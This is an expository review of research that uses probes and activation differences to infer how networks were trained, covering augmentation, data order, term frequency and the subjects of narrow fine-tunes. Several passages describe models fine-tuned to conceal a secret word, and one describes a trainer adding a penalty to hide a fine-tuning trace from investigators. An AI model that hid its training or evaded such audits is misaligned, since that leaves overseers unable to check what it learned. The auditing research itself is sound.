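To study captions, the researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION data, with correlations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between topics and camera settings. Networks trained on the most correlated set had the most distraction, but the accuracy of the linear probes followed no clear pattern. This may be because the two measures respond to different changes. If training stretches the representation along the direction that distinguishes two cameras, the nearest neighbours change, but a linear probe can separate the cameras as easily as before.

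The correlation also changed how probe accuracy varied with depth. In all the ResNet-50s, probes could predict compression well after two blocks and better after three. Accuracy then fell in the network with ordinary training, much as Yan and Huang had found for other properties, but kept rising in the network trained with strong correlations. Deep layers therefore keep information about processing if it helps with the training task.

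### Why sensitivity does not give the augmentation strength

An input-level probe makes predictions about the photograph, but its accuracy is a property of the network. The augmentation strength used in training is hard to infer from this accuracy, because quite different training histories can lead to almost the same value.

Training with extra augmentation lowered the accuracy of compression prediction from 37.3% to 30.7%. Stojnić and colleagues got 31.2% without retraining the network, by adding a linear layer after it. They alternated between fitting a classifier to predict compression from the layer's output and adjusting the layer to make the classifier fail, while keeping the output close to the original embedding. They also trained on artificially generated images, all with the same high-quality compression, and got 29.9%. These three accuracies are too similar to show which network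 was trained with extra augmentation.

A network can also remain sensitive to an alteration used in its training. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) used a small neural network to identify, from an image's embedding, which of 30 alterations had been made to the image, if any. Its accuracy was between 93% and 98% across six kinds of embedding. One kind came from SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of an image. This embedding was fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness, but it was sensitive to blur, even though SimCLR's training had included blur.

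How sensitive a network seems to image processing also depends on which layer one probes. SimCLR adds a few layers, called the projection head, which users discard after training. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, included Gaussian noise and rotation in training and fitted small neural networks to detect them. Before the head, accuracy was 99.5% for noise and 67.6% for rotation. After the head, it was 59.6% and 25.6%, where chance is 50% and 25%.

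Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, offers a geometric explanation. Suppose that slightly increasing an alteration moves the representation before the head by a vector $v$. The head's output then moves by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the head's slopes. Training penalises only movement of the output, so it is enough for $Jv$ to be zero. For instance, if the first unit before the head responds to content and the second to noise, increasing the noise might give $v = (0, 3)$. A head that passes on only the first unit has $J = (1 \;\; 0)$, so $Jv = 0$. The noise does not affect the output, but the layer before the head still registers it at full strength.

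The training objective can weaken the link further. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) adds the prediction of crops and colour changes to self-supervised training. The networks retained information about these alterations and performed better on other tasks, however strong the colour changes were. A network trained this way could be sensitive to colour because of its augmentation.

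### Sensitivity as a feature for a network-level probe

Measured sensitivity can still help predict a training choice if the researcher has other networks for which that choice is known. A network-level probe could then take each network's sensitivity to several alterations at several layers as input, instead of its activations.

Accuracy is an awkward measure for this because it cannot exceed 100%. Brightness would be useless in Yan and Huang's ranking test, for example, since almost every network would get a perfect score. A better measure is the distance between altered and unaltered images relative to their spread. Let $\Delta$ be the average change in the activations when one alters the images, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations across images, which describes how they vary and is assumed to be invertible. The distance $d$ is given by

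$$d^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

If the activations follow normal distributions with the same spread before and after the alteration, the best linear probe has an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Accuracies of 69%, 84% and 98% correspond to distances $d$ of about 1, 2 and 4.

This measure needs no alignment between networks. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix $A$ changes $\Delta$ to $A^\top \Delta$ and $\Sigma$ to $A^\top \Sigma A$, and the two changes cancel in $d$. Like CCA, $d$ therefore misses a trace that consists only of stretching. Distraction could detect such a trace, because stretching changes the nearest neighbours.

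The 60 networks from the earlier protocol would be enough for a first test. One could alter the test photographs with noise, blur, compression, resizing, colour changes and sharpening, then measure $d$ after each of ResNet-18's four stages. This would give 24 columns instead of ten million. The alterations must be the same for every network, and the split should again leave out whole seeds.

Using several alterations should help distinguish training histories that look the same on one. The ResNet-50 with extra augmentation and the one with the added linear layer were nearly equal on compression, but differed on resizing (53.1% against 56.1%) and camera manufacturer (21.4% against 19.4%). Stojnić and colleagues report one figure for each, so these gaps might be no larger than those between two seeds. Sensitivities to different alterations tend to rise and fall together, as in the experiment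 with correlated compression. If they do so almost perfectly, 24 columns contain little more information than one.

None of these studies fitted a regression of this kind. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with the strength of a correlation across seven levels. However, both their study and that of Ramos and colleagues tested the combination of colour changes, grayscale and blur only as present or absent, so it is still unknown whether sensitivity changes steadily with augmentation *strength*. Even a successful regression would rely on altered photographs, so it could not replace the direct test on clean ones. But a regression could use both the aligned clean responses and the sensitivities, and its errors on held-out seeds could be compared with those of a regression on the clean responses alone.

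## Traces of the order and content of training data

Augmentation strength and weight decay apply to a whole training run, but a network is trained on some items earlier than others. Researchers can therefore use input-level probes to study data order within a single network.

### When a language model learned about a name

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built their six-stage model from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The training data consisted of questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures, covering their birth, region, occupation and so on. Each figure had a random string, such as "sjdhf", as an alias. In each stage, the model trained for five passes on a different sixth of the aliases.

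The researchers probed the model's activations on a question that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, such as what a given alias means. Every alias has the same number of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes one by one), so activations at the same position are comparable. They took the aliases of two stages, fitted a logistic regression to the activations for 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%.

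The probes worked best at the end of the alias and at the end of the question, in the upper half of the model's 16 layers. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart than distant ones, and stages 1 and 2 were harder to tell apart than stages 5 and 6. These are the accuracies for the first stage against the last, where chance is 50%:

| Model and data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, random strings as aliases | Over 90% |
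| Llama-3.2-1B, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | About 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 85% |
| Control: all six datasets mixed from the start | 50% |
| Control: no fine-tuning | 50% |
| Control: shuffled probe labels | 50% |

The result therefore depends on training in stages but not on repeating sentences. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced the five passes with a single pass over five times as many different sentences.

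They also averaged the activations for each stage, which gives six points $c_1, \dots, c_6$, and projected these points onto the direction from $c_1$ to $c_6$. This separates stages 1 and 6 by construction, but the other four could have fallen in any of 24 orders, and they fell in the order of training, on a nearly straight line. A direction computed from stages 5 and 6 alone also put the earlier stages in the right order, while directions computed from the oldest neighbouring stages misplaced a few stages.

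Four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel lines. All four started from the same pretrained model, so the lines could be compared without first aligning the models' representations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, and that models trained from scratch on different data would not share it.

The trace is small compared with the other variation in the activations. The plane that best fits the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the variance between individual activations, and the main principal components do not separate early aliases from late ones.

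### Recency, repetition and mixed data

A probe that separates early from late stages could be detecting when the model was first trained on an alias, when it was last trained on it, or something related to both. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the data of one earlier stage as a seventh stage. The average for that stage moved to the most recent end of the line, which rules out time since first exposure. Sometimes the stages that had originally followed it also moved in that direction, and their order reversed.

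Aliases the model had not yet seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones. A direction that separates seen from unseen aliases also put the six stages in the correct order, so the order may be a finer version of the distinction between known and unknown names.

The stage with 15 passes moved towards the recent end, so longer training has a similar effect to more recent training. The researchers expect that if a stage of 30 passes were followed by a stage of 3, the two could appear in the wrong order. An investigator who does not know how long each stage lasted could therefore mistake a heavily repeated dataset for a recent one.

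Training then continued for 30 passes over all six datasets mixed together. Nothing in this training distinguished the stages, yet the probe's accuracy at telling the first stage from the last fell only to about 63%, or about 60% with the more natural aliases. Most of the drop occurred in the first few passes. By the earlier formula for normally distributed activations, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a distance of 2.6 standard deviations between the stages and 63% to a distance of 0.7, so about a quarter of the separation remained.

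These figures are the best among several layers and token positions, which biases them upward. But with roughly 1,070 test aliases, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so this selection could not raise accuracy from 50% to 63%. Recency does not explain the remaining signal, because by then the model had seen all the aliases equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task.

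The trace of training order is much weaker for individual training examples than for names. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage that contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely. Probes are therefore likely to be less accurate at dating a single document in the training data than the 90% figure suggests.

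The model can also learn to report which training stage an alias came from. After fine-tuning it in two stages, the researchers trained it further to do this, and it was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the extra training. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information without being taught to.

### Could the probe be detecting confidence?

A model is usually more confident about names it has seen recently, so a probe might detect confidence instead of training order. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the probe's training data on six statistics of the activations, such as the norm and the largest value, and seven of the logits, such as entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

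The researchers treated the two groups of statistics separately. Within each group, they divided the range of each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late aliases in every combination of bins. If a combination contained 100 late aliases and 20 early ones, they kept 20 of each. Six statistics with 15 bins each give over eleven million combinations, so this balancing discards a lot of data. For a fair comparison, the researchers also fitted probes to random subsets of the same size as the balanced ones.

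Balancing either group of statistics reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions, and these were the same two for both groups. Late aliases had norms about 4.5% larger than early ones at the last token, but the probe still reached about 70% accuracy at another position where the average norms were identical.

The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced how uncertain and how varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so confidence probably explains part, but not all, of the probe's success.

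Drori proposed a related explanation in the post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. If a model predicts recently learned material better, a probe for training order might be detecting successful predictions. Drori fitted a linear map from the activation at each token of a text to the logit, or score, that Llama-3.2-1B had given that token when predicting it. In most layers of the second half of the model, the map explained over 60% of the variation in these logits.

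The explanation is plausible for this experiment. A model that has recently learned the alias "sjdhf" should be better at predicting the alias's later letters from the earlier ones, and the end of the alias is one of the places where the probes worked best. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the probabilities the model had assigned to previous tokens, which is close to what Drori measured, and the balancing had almost no effect at most of the last ten positions.

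Neither result shows how much of the 90% comes from prediction accuracy, because the researchers balanced each group of statistics separately and a probe could combine several weak cues. One could fit a second probe on only the logits of the correct tokens and compare its accuracy with the original's. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, in models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the order of pretraining data leaves a similar trace.

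### Opposite orders followed by identical training

The mixed training shows that traces of order can survive inside one language model. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared whole networks to look for lasting effects of order. Each pair of small image networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order, with ten passes over each half. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same batches.

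In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu compared their representations at that point with CKA, the similarity score that needs no matching of units, and calculated a history score

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

from the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. The score is 0 if CKA finds no difference. The average was 0.139, and the two networks of a pair gave different answers for about 3% of the test images.

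The difference showed no sign of fading with more training. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates of shared training and 0.190 after 50,000, by which point accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. The increase could be due to chance. The score was 0.162 when both halves of the training contained all ten digits, upright in one half and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect does not depend on learning different classes at different times.

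It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks. Small early differences can grow during training (the "butterfly effect"), so two networks trained on the same task order but with differently shuffled batches might also diverge. Mutlu does not report this comparison. If such networks also scored 0.139, the result would only show that training is sensitive to its early steps.

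The CKA score stays the same when the two networks are swapped, so it cannot show which of them learned 0 to 4 first. Decoding the order would require a network-level probe, fitted to the aligned representations of some pairs and tested on others. The 40 networks from the main experiment would be enough for a first attempt.

Mutlu's own probes, which predicted the digit in an image from the fully connected layer, give a hint that this might work. With 500 labelled images per digit, probe accuracy was practically equal for the two training orders. With 50 per digit, it was about half a percentage point higher on average for networks that had started with 0 to 4, and those networks had the higher accuracy in 15 of 20 pairs. Guessing that the network with the higher probe accuracy had started with 0 to 4 would therefore have been right for 15 pairs, but this rule comes from the same 20 pairs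 and would need testing on new ones.

The activation function may affect how long such differences last. ReLU, the function in the main experiment, outputs zero for all negative inputs, so a unit with a negative input doesn't learn from that example. LeakyReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, so the unit can still learn. At the same learning rate, the score after 50,000 updates was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and it was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs.

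In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the kind of baselines that Mutlu's experiment lacks. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children who change languages when they are adopted. One model learned German first, but after 4,000 updates on French, its German recognition was hardly better than with scrambled audio. By the end of training, it was about as accurate in French as a model that had never learned German (93.6% against 93.7%).

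Plantinga and colleagues then fitted linear probes to recognise German speech sounds from each of the model's 12 layers. In the lowest four layers, the probes were more accurate for the model trained early on German than for the French-only model. They were also more accurate there for a model that had started with English, presumably because English and German have similar sounds. But across six combinations of languages, early exposure to the tested language helped more than early exposure to another language.

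The researchers also compared tables of similarities between recordings. They defined the trace as how much more closely the switched model resembled a German-only model than a French-only model did. The trace was 8.3% for the model with early German and 6.3% for the one with early English, with overlapping margins of error. This measure is therefore more reliable for detecting an earlier language than for identifying it.

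The traces also affected later learning. Models with early exposure relearned their first language 14% faster than models without that exposure learned it. Replacing their lowest layers with those of a model without the exposure removed a significant part of this advantage. A probe for training order may therefore work best on early layers. Mutlu's score excludes the first convolutional layer, so it could miss part of the trace.

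### How often a term occurred in the training data

Besides when an item occurred, one can ask how often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated this from the way a model completes facts. Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between them, but for some kinds of fact a single linear map is a good approximation:

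$$o \approx W s + b$$

Merullo and colleagues calculated $W$ and $b$ for each of 25 relations, such as musician and instrument or country and capital. They averaged the model's slopes over eight examples and scaled $W$ up because the slopes tend to be too small. They then scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the map gives the same word as the full model. Causality is the share of cases in which an edit based on the map succeeds, such as changing the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model predicts "guitar".

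The more often the two halves of a relation's facts had occurred together in the training text of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, the higher the relation's causality score, with a correlation of 0.82. Causality was nearly perfect above roughly 1,000 to 2,000 joint occurrences in the two larger models studied, and above about 4,400 in a smaller one. This held for early checkpoints as well as finished models, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training.

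The researchers predicted the counts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the map's scores, the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy. This is a nonlinear regression on a few summary scores, unlike a linear probe on activations. They tested it on relations left out of the fit and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

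For answers such as "trumpet", about 70% of the predictions were correct. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for a regression that used only the probability and accuracy. Predictions of joint occurrence counts were barely better than always guessing the average.

The regression also carried over to another model, GPT-J, which has different training data. These are the shares of correct predictions for the answers' counts:

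| Inputs | Fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Including the map's scores | 65% | 49% |
| Probability and accuracy only | 42% | 41% |
| None (always the average count) | 31% | 41% |

The map's scores clearly help in one direction. In the other, the gain is eight points, but results varied by about twelve, so the evidence for transfer is weaker there. The researchers needed no alignment because faithfulness and causality have the same meaning in every model, but they adjusted for the total amount of training text.

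An estimate based on a single fact can be far off. The regression estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" from GPT-J's scores on a question about Prince William's mother, but only 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. Anyone using the method should combine several facts about the same term.

### The subject of a narrow fine-tune

The regression on counts requires a list of terms to ask about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recovered the subject of fine-tuning data without such a list. Their method requires the model from before fine-tuning as well as the finished one. They ran both on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

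$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $j$ is the token position. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so they serve the same purpose as clean photographs do for networks trained with noise.

Averaging over many texts isolates the change that they all share. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by a constant vector of length 0.1, and also by a vector of length 1 whose direction varies at random from text to text. For a single text, the constant part is hard to see. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to a length of about 0.01, while the constant part stays at 0.1, about ten times as long.

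This method produces a vector without labels or fitted coefficients, so it is not a standard linear probe. Minder and colleagues interpreted the vector with three existing tools. The logit lens passes the vector through the last step of the model, which turns activations into scores for tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds the vector to the activations while the model is writing. When they steered a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake baking methods.

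They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had learned from harmful advice. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. An AI agent received the readouts and described what the fine-tuning was about. A second model, which had the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly means that the agent found the general subject.

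| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could try on both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readouts | None | 82% | 24% |
| Activation readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the preference for cats without trying any prompts, even though the fine-tuning data consisted of numbers. The grades also stayed high when the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained models that preceded chat training. This difference included the effects of chat training, but the effects of the narrow fine-tuning still dominated.

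Minder and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, shifting all activations towards cakes improves every prediction. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's. Errors on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and errors on ordinary web text fell in two of them.

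The method works best on unusually uniform data. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and results for models adapted to a whole professional field fell in between.

### Other ways to interpret the difference

Several studies in 2026 changed how researchers interpreted the vector. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the logit lens at every layer and also addresses a weakness of using it in the middle of a model. The logit lens relies on a direction having the same meaning in a middle layer as at the output. To avoid relying on this, the study multiplies the vector $\bar{\delta}$ by a matrix $J$ of derivatives of the last layer's activations with respect to the middle layer's. The product $J\bar{\delta}$ approximates how much adding the vector would change the final activation, and this change can then be converted into tokens.

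Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used natural language autoencoders to describe how activations differed between four language models and versions of them that concealed a secret word. Such an autoencoder consists of one model that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. With neutral prompts, the descriptions of the differences contained the secret word for most versions.

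The most informative positions were in the fixed text before the user's prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so activations there cannot depend on which test prompt follows. At later positions, prompts about the guessing game shifted activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts, which shows that a trace can be much stronger on inputs that resemble the training data.

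A fluent description can also contain words unrelated to the model under study. The autoencoders' descriptions included "book" for almost every version, even those with other secret words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore also counted how often each secret word came up for the wrong versions. Most words came up much more often for the right one. Further training on differences raised the average rate for new secret words from 9.2% to 35.8% in one model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% in another.

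They also compared methods on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, using the agent and grading of Minder and colleagues. The original method had the highest average grade (3.55), followed by a model trained to answer questions about activations (3.18), the autoencoder (2.67), and an agent without access to activations (1.80). This is thin evidence for an overall order, because there were only three fine-tuned models and the order differed between them.

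### When other training data weakens the trace

If uniform data causes the shift, varied data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts and added ordinary web text. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade did not exceed 2 in any setting, and with twice as much web text, steering had almost no effect. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain part of the weakening.

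In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they compared vision-language models before and after fine-tuning on medical, food or satellite images. The average difference in activations was about equally large whether the model received the correct image, a blank one or noise, so the trace does not depend on the content of the image. Replacing half the medical training data with general data reduced the difference by only about 5%.

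The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Zeng and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant, while Minder and colleagues added text to a fixed set of documents. More importantly, Zeng and colleagues measured the length of the difference vector, while Minder and colleagues measured whether the vector's subject was recognisable. A vector can keep its length while its direction shifts from representing medicine to representing something more general.

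In the medical model, the trace affected performance. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting 0.6 times the trace from the activations raised accuracy to 45.7%, but subtracting 1.2 times the trace lowered it to 3.0%. Subtracting the average trace of the other two subjects made performance worse at every strength.

The trace also grew with training. Its size at the strongest point more than doubled between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although its direction had largely settled by step 5,000. Size might therefore indicate how long a model was trained, but only if the mixing ratio and the data are known or vary little.

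A trainer can deliberately suppress the trace. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the average activations of the fine-tuned and original models in one layer. In the medical model, this reduced the trace in that layer from 25.8 to 0.7, while performance on general data improved. The strongest remaining trace was in a later layer, so an investigator who examined only the penalised layer could wrongly conclude that the model had not been narrowly fine-tuned.

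## What successful decoding does and does not show

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too much from a probe that works. A probe's accuracy in predicting the noise does not show that the probe detects only noise, that the network represents how it was trained, or that the network uses this information. Each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

### Variation with the setting

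If a regression predicts the training noise of left-out networks better than chance, the networks' representations must vary with the noise in some regular way. He and colleagues can also conclude that the noise caused this variation, because they chose the noise levels and kept the other settings fixed. Comparing published networks would not justify this conclusion, since a laboratory that trains with strong noise may also train for longer.

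The conclusion applies only to the one architecture, seed, layer and range of noise sampled. With ten times the weight decay, the same noise might move the representation in a different direction.

High accuracy also doesn't mean the effect is large. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes reliably distinguished early from late names, although the activations for the two groups appeared to overlap substantially.

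### Noise, or something that varies with it

A probe that predicts noise well at one level of weight decay may be responding to the sum of noise and weight decay, as it must in the linear model. Testing this requires varying the two independently.

A suitable design is to train one network for each combination of four noise variances, four strengths of weight decay and five seeds, which takes 80 runs. Varying the weight decay should change the representation about as much as varying the noise does, which can be checked with a few pilot runs. The probe then predicts the noise variance for networks trained with held-out seeds.

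Suppose that, as in the linear model, only the sum leaves a trace, and that both settings take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With weight decay held at zero, a probe could predict the noise variance perfectly. In the crossed design, the best possible prediction is half the sum, and $R^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. More generally, if $V_n$ and $V_w$ are the variances of the two settings across the networks, measured on a scale on which they have equal effects, the ceiling is

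$$R^2 = \frac{V_n}{V_n + V_w}$$

If weight decay varies only half as widely as noise on this scale, the ceiling rises to 0.8. A probe can then score well without distinguishing the two settings, so the pilot runs matter.

The predictions are more informative than $R^2$. When weight decay rises by 0.25 and the noise stays the same, the prediction doesn't change if the probe responds only to noise, but rises by 0.125 if it responds to the sum of the two. One can also fit the probe on the networks without weight decay and apply it to the others. In the linear model, the probe would predict a noise variance of 0.75 for a network trained with a variance of 0.25 and weight decay of 0.5.

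Accuracy is harder to hold fixed because it is a result of training, not a setting. Keeping only networks with, say, 93% accuracy can bring back a correlation between settings that the crossed design removed. If noise and weight decay both lower accuracy, the remaining networks with strong noise will tend to have weak weight decay, and vice versa. A probe could then predict the noise from the trace of weight decay.

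It is better to save every network at many points during training and use the first checkpoint that reaches a given accuracy on clean images. If all 80 networks reach that accuracy, they all stay in the analysis, so noise and weight decay remain uncorrelated. But networks with stronger noise will probably take longer to reach it, so training length will vary with the noise.

The researcher therefore has to run the analysis twice, once on checkpoints with equal accuracy and once on checkpoints trained for equal numbers of epochs. A probe that responds only to accuracy fails the first analysis, and one that responds only to training length fails the second. Fitting the probe on one set of checkpoints and testing it on the other is stricter, because the probe then cannot rely on a different cue in each analysis. He et al. used a one-cycle schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls,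 so checkpoints from different epochs would also differ in learning rate. A constant rate would avoid this.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may respond to another setting the experiment didn't vary, such as the optimizer or a second type of augmentation.

### Does the network represent its own training?

Even if a probe responds specifically to noise, its success does not by itself show that a single network "encodes" or "represents" the noise it was trained with. The probe relies on comparisons between networks that only the researcher can make. Its regression coefficients come from dozens of networks with known noise levels, and the alignment requires a reference network. A single trained network has only its own weights and activations, and its training noise is the same whatever picture it receives.

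The standard measure of information makes the difference exact. The mutual information between two variables $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the uncertainty about its value, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains when one knows $Y$. Let $X$ be the training noise and $Y$ the activations. In a collection of networks with four equally common noise levels, $H(X)$ is 2 bits, and if the activations always reveal the level, the mutual information is also 2 bits. Within one network, the training noise has only one value, so $H(X)$ is zero and the mutual information is zero too.

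#### Information as enough

Whether carrying information is enough for representation is an old dispute. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the views found in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels, without ranking them:

- An internal state represents whatever it carries information about.
- The information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Linear decoding is a typical test at this level.
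- The state must actually affect what the system does.

On the first view, a network's activations represent its training noise in the same sense that a person's heart rate represents excitement. This view has serious defenders. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on a long tradition that explains representation in terms of information, such as the information smoke carries about fire. On such a theory, a successful probe is relevant evidence, and language models could in principle represent the world.

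Containing information about a property is a very weak condition for representing it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as estimating mutual information and derives that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. If containing information were enough, the typed sentence would represent its grammar as well as BERT does.

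The second view avoids this by also requiring that the information be in a usable format. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability. But whether a format is usable depends on what uses it. In a network-level probe, the information is used by a regression outside the network, with access to many networks.

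#### Demanding use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because its owner uses it to navigate, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing the owner does with the map relates to ink.

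Training noise is like the ink, because a classifier trained with noise of 0.04 sorts cats from trucks, and none of its behaviour concerns the number 0.04. Yetman doesn't claim that all four conditions are necessary, so someone could still defend a looser sense of "represent", but the network would then also represent its seed, its learning rate and every other influence on its weights.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar problem for theories that explain a state's content only by its causes. If a badly lit horse triggers the state that dogs normally trigger, such a theory cannot easily explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or badly lit horse". The paper argues that content also depends on how the rest of the system is set up to use the state.

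Yetman also discusses three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed for language models: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The third is hard to apply to training noise. If a network trained at a noise level of 0.02 happened to have activations typical of 0.04, the researcher's prediction would be wrong, but the network would have made no error. Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion because accuracy alone does not explain success. An accurate map, for example, leads to failure when its owner reads it the wrong way round.

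Many philosophers combine the two approaches. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is widely believed that neither information nor use can give a complete theory by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes both accuracy and use among its conditions for attributing a belief to a language model.

#### When the comparison lies inside the network

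The case for representation is stronger in the experiment on training order. A single language model had learned some names early and others late, so the difference existed within that model. After further fine-tuning, the model could classify names as learned early or late.

A comparable test for training noise could train an image network to output its own noise level, but the network could succeed by giving the same answer for every picture, without using its activations. A better test would train two networks to output different noise levels, then connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Baker and colleagues describe this technique, called stitching, as a way to compare representations by their effects. If the output matched the noise level of the network that supplied the early layers, the later layers would be responding to a trace in the activations. If it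 matched that of the network that supplied the later layers, the answer would probably be a constant stored in those layers.

### Decodable but not needed

Even when a property varies within one network, a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless for the task. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. One set of networks trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Tense could not help these networks because it never varied. Another set trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

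A small nonlinear probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one architecture, it was right 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, where chance is 50%. The researchers did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four architectures and all three properties, the probe's accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points between the two kinds of training.

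Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word learned earlier from other text. When training started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to 60–64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

In a final experiment, the researchers made up strings of letters and inserted a "c" at random into half of them. The letter was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep irrelevant information. An ordinary network may still use tense, but these results show that the probe's accuracy would be about the same if the network ignored tense.

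### Removing a property

A direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions that probe used from the activations, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's last step, which predicts a word.

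Any such change might do damage, so the researchers also removed equally many random directions for comparison. These are the results in percent for activations from the last layer:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
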